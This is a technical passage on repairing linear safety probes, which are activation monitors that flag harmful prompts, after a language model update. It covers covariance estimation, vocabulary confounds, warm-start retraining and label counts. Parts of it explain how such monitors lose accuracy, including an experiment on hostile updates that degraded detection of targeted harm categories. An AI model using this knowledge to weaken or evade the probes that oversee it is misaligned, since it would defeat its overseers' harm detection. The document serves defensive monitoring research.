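A team could combine new class means with the old model's covariance, estimated from the old labelled activations. No known study has tested this on an updated model. It makes sense only if the update left the covariance largely unchanged. If h′ ≈ Fh + f, the new covariance is approximately FΣFᵀ, which can be very different from Σ. In the two-coordinate example, if an update swapped the coordinates, using the old covariance would give an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.66 for the plain mean difference.

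Unlabelled activations from the new model offer a safer source. If a share π of the prompts has the property, the covariance of all activations together is

Σ_all = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

The extra term acts only along Δμ, so by a standard matrix identity, (Σ_all + λI)⁻¹Δμ points in the same direction as (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. The team can therefore estimate the covariance from thousands of unlabelled prompts and use the contrast set only for the means. This result is also a derivation, and it assumes that the unlabelled prompts vary in the same way as the two classes. It is exact for the true Δμ and approximate for an estimated one.

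Knowing the covariance doesn't remove the error in the means, and fully correcting for the covariance can make that error matter more. The Fisher discriminant in effect rescales the activations until they vary equally in every direction, which spreads the error over all 4,096 dimensions. The R = 455 half of the earlier table then applies, and with 100 examples per class, AUROC would be only 0.75 even if the team knew the covariance perfectly.

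Working in fewer dimensions limits this problem. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies the covariance correction only within the 200 directions of largest variance when measuring how accurately its probes classify. If those directions contained all the separation between classes in the running example, 100 examples per class would give an AUROC of about 0.96. However, a narrow concept, such as the personal information that Duan's privacy probes detected, may lie along low-variance directions, which this method would discard.

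A simpler correction is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before subtracting the means. It needs only unlabelled prompts and would fix the problem in the two-coordinate example, but it does not account for correlations between coordinates.

### When the direction measures something else

A mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two halves of the contrast set. Toxic texts tend to have negative sentiment, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, so a direction computed from toxic and pleasant texts mixes toxicity with sentiment. A larger set of the same kind would only estimate that mixture more precisely.

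Alarming vocabulary is the likely confound for a harm probe. Suppose harm and alarming words each shift the activations by 3 standard deviations, in perpendicular directions. If every harmful prompt in the contrast set uses alarming words and no benign prompt does, the mean difference lies halfway between the two directions and separates the set with an AUROC of 0.999.

If the team sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary benign prompts, it will flag 42% of benign prompts that contain alarming words. It will also catch only 42% of harmful prompts that avoid such words, while a probe that measured harm alone would catch 75%.

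High accuracy on the contrast set doesn't show that the direction tracks the intended concept. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), linear directions almost perfectly separated even classes that differed only in which version of the text the model received. A mean-difference direction from another data set, applied without refitting, had AUROCs between 0.19 and 0.92.

A team that saved the old probe's scores can check whether the new direction measures the same thing. It runs the same prompts through the new model and correlates the new scores with the old ones, separately for harmful and benign prompts. Combining the classes hides differences between the two sets of scores, because any two scores that separate the classes will be strongly correlated. In the vocabulary example, the correlation is 0.92 over an evenly balanced contrast set but only 0.71 within each class.

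A low correlation within a class can also come from sampling error or a poor choice of λ. Reading the prompts with the largest disagreements helps distinguish these causes. If the direction responds to vocabulary, the benign prompts whose scores rose most will be full of alarming words, whereas prompts affected by random error are less likely to have anything obvious in common. The check has to include benign prompts with alarming words, because prompts that resemble the contrast set would not reveal the difference.

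A new direction that disagrees with the old probe may still be better. If the old probe relied on vocabulary, a better contrast set would lower the agreement while improving detection. The team can tell which probe to trust only by testing both on labelled prompts that separate harmfulness from vocabulary, such as XSTest's harmless questions about killing a computer process. The team can also add these prompts to the next contrast set, along with harmful prompts that use the same words, so that subtracting the means largely cancels the effect of vocabulary.

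## Retraining from the old weights with few labels

A team with a small labelled set can start training at the old probe's weights and adjust them, which is called a warm start. For the usual kind of linear probe, a warm start alone saves no labels, because training ends at the same weights wherever it begins. The old weights help only if training stops early or includes a penalty for moving away from them. In the worked example below, with a well-chosen penalty, old weights that are 29 degrees off help as much as about 100 extra labels. No known study has measured how many labels this saves on an updated language model.

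### Why the starting point makes no difference

Shire and Kim fit their probes by minimising ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the logistic losses. Only one weight vector minimises this objective. Suppose two different vectors, w₁ and w₂, both did. Each logistic loss is convex, so the summed loss at their midpoint is no higher than the average of its values at w₁ and w₂. The term ½‖w‖² is lower at the midpoint than its average by ⅛‖w₁ − w₂‖². The midpoint would therefore have a lower total than either minimum, which is impossible. The best offset b is also unique if the labels include both classes, so training to convergence then gives the same probe whether it starts from the old weights, zero or random numbers.

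Starting from the old weights may reduce the number of training steps, but fitting a linear probe takes very little computation anyway. Shire and Kim allow at most 2,000 steps, which take about 33 million operations per prompt for a probe with 4,096 weights. Running a 7-billion-parameter model on a 100-token prompt takes about 1.4 trillion operations, roughly 40,000 times as many.

Early stopping changes this because it makes the final weights depend on where training began. Suppose the loss is a squared error with curvature s along some direction, where a higher s means the labels determine the weight more precisely. After t gradient steps of size η, a fraction (1 − ηs)ᵗ of the old weight's error along that direction remains. For small s, a penalty of strength λ = 1/(ηt) would leave about the same fraction, so a hundred steps of size 0.01 act roughly like a penalty of strength 1.

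The starting point also matters if a team has fewer labels than weights and uses no penalty. Gradient descent can then change w only by adding combinations of the labelled activations. With 100 labels and 4,096 weights, the old weight vector's components in at least 3,996 dimensions stay unchanged. The usual ridge penalty would instead shrink those components to zero.

### Penalising distance from the old weights

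An explicit penalty is easier to control than early stopping. It works like the penalty suggested earlier for ridge maps, which pulls the new weights towards the old ones, but it fits new labels instead of the old probe's scores. The team minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))) + (λ/2)‖w − w_old‖²,

where the sum runs over the new labelled examples. The offset b has no penalty, so it can follow a shift in the scores freely.

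As with that map, fitting w means finding a correction v = w − w_old. A very large λ forces v to zero, so the result is the old probe with a new offset.

The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each new weight is normally distributed around its old value with a standard deviation of 1/√λ. The usual ridge penalty is equivalent to the same prior centred on zero.

The ridge penalties that work for ordinary probes give a rough scale for λ. Dividing Shire and Kim's objective by C gives a penalty of strength λ = 1/C. They tried eight values of C between 0.0001 and 1, and their selection procedure always gave 0.001 or 0.003, so λ was about 1,000 or 330. A λ of 1,000 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.03 per weight, or a typical length of 2 for a vector of 4,096 weights.

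A penalty centred on a good old probe can be stronger than one centred on zero. If the old weights and the best new weights both have length L and the angle between them is θ, the squared distance between them is 2L²(1 − cos θ). At 30 degrees this is 0.27L², compared with a squared distance of L² from zero, so λ can be almost four times as large. The two distances are equal at 60 degrees, and at larger angles the old weights are a worse centre than zero.

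Fitting a multiplier, a, for the old score makes the method less sensitive to errors in the old weights. The score becomes a(w_old·h) + v·h + b, with the penalty on v alone. The fit can then shrink the old weights if they are too long, and the old direction is useful at any angle below 90 degrees from the new one.

### Converting the old weights to the new scaling

Most probes use standardised activations, so their weights depend on the means and standard deviations of the old model. If the team standardises the new activations with new constants, it has to convert the old weights first. For coordinate j, with old mean m_j and standard deviation σ_j and new values m′_j and σ′_j, the converted weight and offset are

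u_j = w_j · σ′_j/σ_j

b′ = b + Σ w_j(m′_j − m_j)/σ_j.

For example, take a single coordinate with weight 1, offset 0, an old mean of 10 and an old standard deviation of 2. An activation of 14 has a score of 2. If the new mean is 12 and the new standard deviation is 4, the same activation has a standardised value of 0.5, and the old weight and offset give a score of 0.5. The converted weight is 2 and the offset is 1, which give the correct score of 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.

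Leaving the weights unconverted is equivalent to restandardising the old probe before training. This may be a better or worse starting point than converting them, and a team can compare both versions on its labelled prompts. The choice matters because distances between weight vectors change with the coordinates, so the same λ can give a different probe. This can happen even though every linear probe has an exact equivalent in any other linear coordinates, a property that Lee and Kondor use to justify linear probes.

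The penalty can also be centred on a mapped probe, Aᵀw, instead of w_old, so that retraining uses both unlabelled pairs and a few labels. The evidence so far is discouraging, since 25 labels rarely improved a mapped probe in Lee and Kondor's experiments, but they were transferring probes between separate models.

### How many labels the old weights are worth

Suppose the best weights for the new model have length 1, and the old weights are a squared distance of 0.25 from them. If the old weights also have length 1, the angle between the two is 29 degrees, which is within the range Tsatsos measured for harm directions. Suppose also that a probe trained only on n new labels has an average squared error of 25/n and no systematic bias.

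A blend that gives the old weights a share α has an expected squared error of

α² · 0.25 + (1 − α)² · 25/n.

The best share is α = (25/n)/(0.25 + 25/n), which simplifies to 100/(n + 100).

| New labels | Error of new weights alone | Best share for old weights | Error of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 400 | 0.063 | 20% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 9% | 0.023 |
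| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 1% | 0.0025 |

With the best share, the error is 25/(n + 100), where n is the number of new labels. Using the old weights therefore lowers the error exactly as much as adding 100 labels would, whatever n is. This doubles the effective number of labels for a team with 100 new ones, but increases it by only a tenth for a team with 1,000.

In the running example, where a perfect direction catches 75% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, the old weights would catch 62%, new weights from 100 labels would catch 64%, and the blend of the two would catch 69%. These figures assume that each cluster of activations spreads equally in every direction and that the threshold is reset for each probe.

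Old weights save more labels when the direction has turned less and when it is harder to learn. With the same learning error of 25/n, old weights at 17 degrees would be worth about 290 labels and old weights at 35 degrees about 70. An error of 25/n corresponds to a mean-difference direction with R of about 6, where R is the previous section's ratio of total variance to squared class separation. If R were 455, the error would be about 1,820/n, and old weights at 29 degrees would be worth about 7,300 labels.

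The penalised objective is better than a uniform blend because it moves the probe most in the directions where the labels are informative and changes it little in the others. With a squared loss, it keeps a share λ/(λ + s) of the old weight along each principal direction, where s is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If the objective sums the losses, s grows in proportion to the number of labels n, so one value of λ can give close to the right share at every n. If it averages them, λ has to fall as n grows.

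### Choosing the penalty when labels are scarce

With a hundred labels, a team can choose λ by leave-one-out validation. For each candidate value, it fits the probe 100 times, each time leaving out one example and calculating the loss on that example. The candidates can be a factor of ten apart, and should include a λ so large that the weights stay at their old values.

Average loss is a better criterion than AUROC for choosing λ here. With 50 harmful and 50 benign examples, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than many of the differences between candidates. If several candidates have similar losses and the old probe still ranks prompts well, the largest λ is the cautious choice.

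Kuzborskij and Orabona (2013) analysed a squared-loss version of this method in *Stability and Hypothesis Transfer Learning*. They proved that the leave-one-out error approaches the true error faster when the old classifier is relevant to the new problem, so validation with few labels is most trustworthy when the old probe still works fairly well. They also showed how to limit the harm from an unrelated classifier, so that with enough data the result matches training without it.

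Later work extends such guarantees to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. In *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2023), Tian and Feng fit a model to the old and new data combined, then correct it using the new data alone. Their bounds are better than those for training on only the new data if the old and new weights are close enough.

But Tian and Feng measure closeness by adding up the absolute differences between weights. A rotation can spread a small change over every coordinate. A Euclidean distance of 0.5 spread evenly over 4,096 weights gives a total absolute difference of 32, so two probes that are close in angle may look far apart by this measure. Their method also needs the old training data, which would usually be enough to refit the probe directly.

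Validation is impractical when a team has only a handful of harmful examples, because holding out even a few would leave too little to train on. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) makes this point for probes trained from scratch on an unchanged model. Its experiments combine small numbers of positive examples with 1,750 negative ones for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

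Extra benign examples help only up to a point. If both classes vary equally, the squared error of a mean difference is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of harmful and benign examples. Going from 10 examples of each class to 10 harmful and 1,750 benign examples nearly halves the squared error. Reducing it much further requires more harmful examples.

A team that has full labels for an earlier update can use them to choose λ. It can repeatedly draw 25 or 50 of those labels, retrain the probe with several values of λ, and test each result on the remaining labels. The λ that works best there is a reasonable choice for a similar update. This test could also show that starting from the old weights barely reduces the number of labels needed.

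### When the old weights do harm

In the blending calculation, the best mixture is never worse on average than the new weights alone, but giving the old weights too large a share can increase the error. With 1,000 labels, an equal blend raises the error from 0.025 to 0.069, about the error of a probe trained on 360 labels.

The old probe's mistakes are also hard to remove if the new labels don't cover them. If the old probe relies partly on alarming words, and the new labelled set has the same vocabulary problem as the contrast set in the previous section, the probe can fit the new labels without reducing that reliance, so the penalty preserves it.

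The old weights are a poor point to regularise towards if the team has changed its definition of the property. For example, the team may have labelled any discussion of drugs as harmful in the old data, while its new policy allows medical questions. It may then blame the model update for a failure caused by the change in labels.

Finally, a new model may allow a better probe than the old one did. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* gives an extreme case from pretraining, the long first phase of a model's training. With a million labels, fresh truth probes on OLMo-3 7B had an error of 0.151 at the end of the first pretraining stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. A strong pull towards the first-stage probe's weights might preserve the old accuracy but miss much of this improvement. The error can also rise slightly, as it did to 0.111 in the released base model.

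### What full retraining recovers

Retraining with all available labels gives a practical ceiling for a few-label repair. Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. For a privacy probe that had fallen from 0.855 to 0.715, that recovery would bring it back to 0.852. A few recoveries may have been poor despite the high median, but in at least half of the cases a linear probe at the same layer could recover almost all of the lost AUROC.

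Duan's full training sets were fairly small. Each original probe used 85% of its task's training prompts. If the retrained probes used the same subsets, they had at most 595 labels, or about 270 for the refusal task. If so, several hundred labels would be enough in a typical case. The result doesn't show how much 25 or 100 labels would recover. Duan's repair ladder tried maps first, and they worked, so it never reached its few-label option.

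Shire and Kim refitted probes across 16 sets of layers, ten from public model updates and six from their own fine-tuning runs. They took the median AUROC change in each set, and the median of these 16 values was +0.002. In the eight sets where a base model became a chat model, the median was +0.006 and every change was positive. In a control that ran the same model on different hardware, the change was only −0.00002.

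These small changes are evidence that the updates left the classes about as separable as before. Under Shire and Kim's rule, only calibration has failed if the median change is within 0.01 and the false-positive rate misses its target. They wrote this rule after seeing the result, so it wasn't a prediction. Their frozen probes had also lost almost no AUROC at the selected layers, so retraining had little ranking performance to restore.

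Both studies suggest that the information usually survives an update, but neither shows that a few labels are enough to find it, and neither used the old weights to guide the refit.

### The 19-question test

The closest published test with very few labels kept the same model but changed the data set. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. The probes predicted a reasoning model's final multiple-choice answer from its activations as it worked through a question. They trained the probes on questions from MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, then applied them to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with and without further training on 19 of those questions.

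| Model | Accuracy of transferred probe | After training on 19 questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.77% | 67.78% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 50.74% | 50.95% |

Boppana and colleagues concluded that the extra training barely helped and used the transferred probes unchanged. This is weak evidence that 19 labels are useless, because the extra training used a learning rate of 0.00001 and may hardly have changed the weights. When the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1 probes from scratch at that rate, accuracy stayed near 25.5%, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 88% at a rate 100 times higher.

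The small number of training steps may have made this worse. Training on MMLU-Redux used roughly 4,750 questions in batches of 64 for 20 passes through the data, or about 1,500 steps. With the same settings, 19 questions fit into one batch, so 20 passes would give 20 steps. If 1,500 steps at this learning rate couldn't train a probe, 20 probably couldn't change one much.

The test also didn't include a probe trained from scratch on the 19 questions, so we can't tell whether starting from the old weights helped. A better test would try several learning rates and report how far the weights moved.

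### Direct tests on updated models

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses linear probes to guide fine-tuning meant to make a model less harmful or more honest. After each model update, one version of the method trains the probes from their current weights for a fixed number of steps, while another fits new probes from scratch.

The first version runs for a fixed number of steps, which is a form of early stopping, so the old weights can affect the result. But here the language model is being trained to change its probe scores, and the probes have to stay accurate through many small updates. A different procedure may be best for a monitor after a single ordinary update. The comparison also doesn't vary the number of labels, so it doesn't show how many fewer are needed when starting from the old weights.

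No known study has measured this for an updated checkpoint. A useful test would take probes that had lost a lot of AUROC, such as Duan's privacy probes, and retrain them with 25, 50, 100 and 300 labels. At each label count, it would compare penalties centred on zero, on the old weights and on the mapped weights, with the frozen and mapped probes as baselines. It would need many random draws of the labels, because results from a single draw of 25 could be largely due to chance.

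Until such results exist, a team with few labels may benefit more from testing the probe than from retraining it. In an experiment on hostile updates, Shire and Kim kept between 47 and 99 labelled harmful prompts for each of three harm categories and compared the share that the probe caught before and after each update. This check flagged all eight attacked models in which detection of the targeted category had fallen by at least 10 percentage points at both the old threshold and a reset one. Checks based on overall AUROC and benign scores had missed at least five of the eight.

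Shire and Kim designed the check after seeing the attacks' results, and it measured the size of the losses only roughly. With 50 harmful prompts, a catch rate of 75% has a standard error of about 6 points, so small losses would go unnoticed. A team with 100 labels for retraining may need to hold out half of them to check whether the repair worked.
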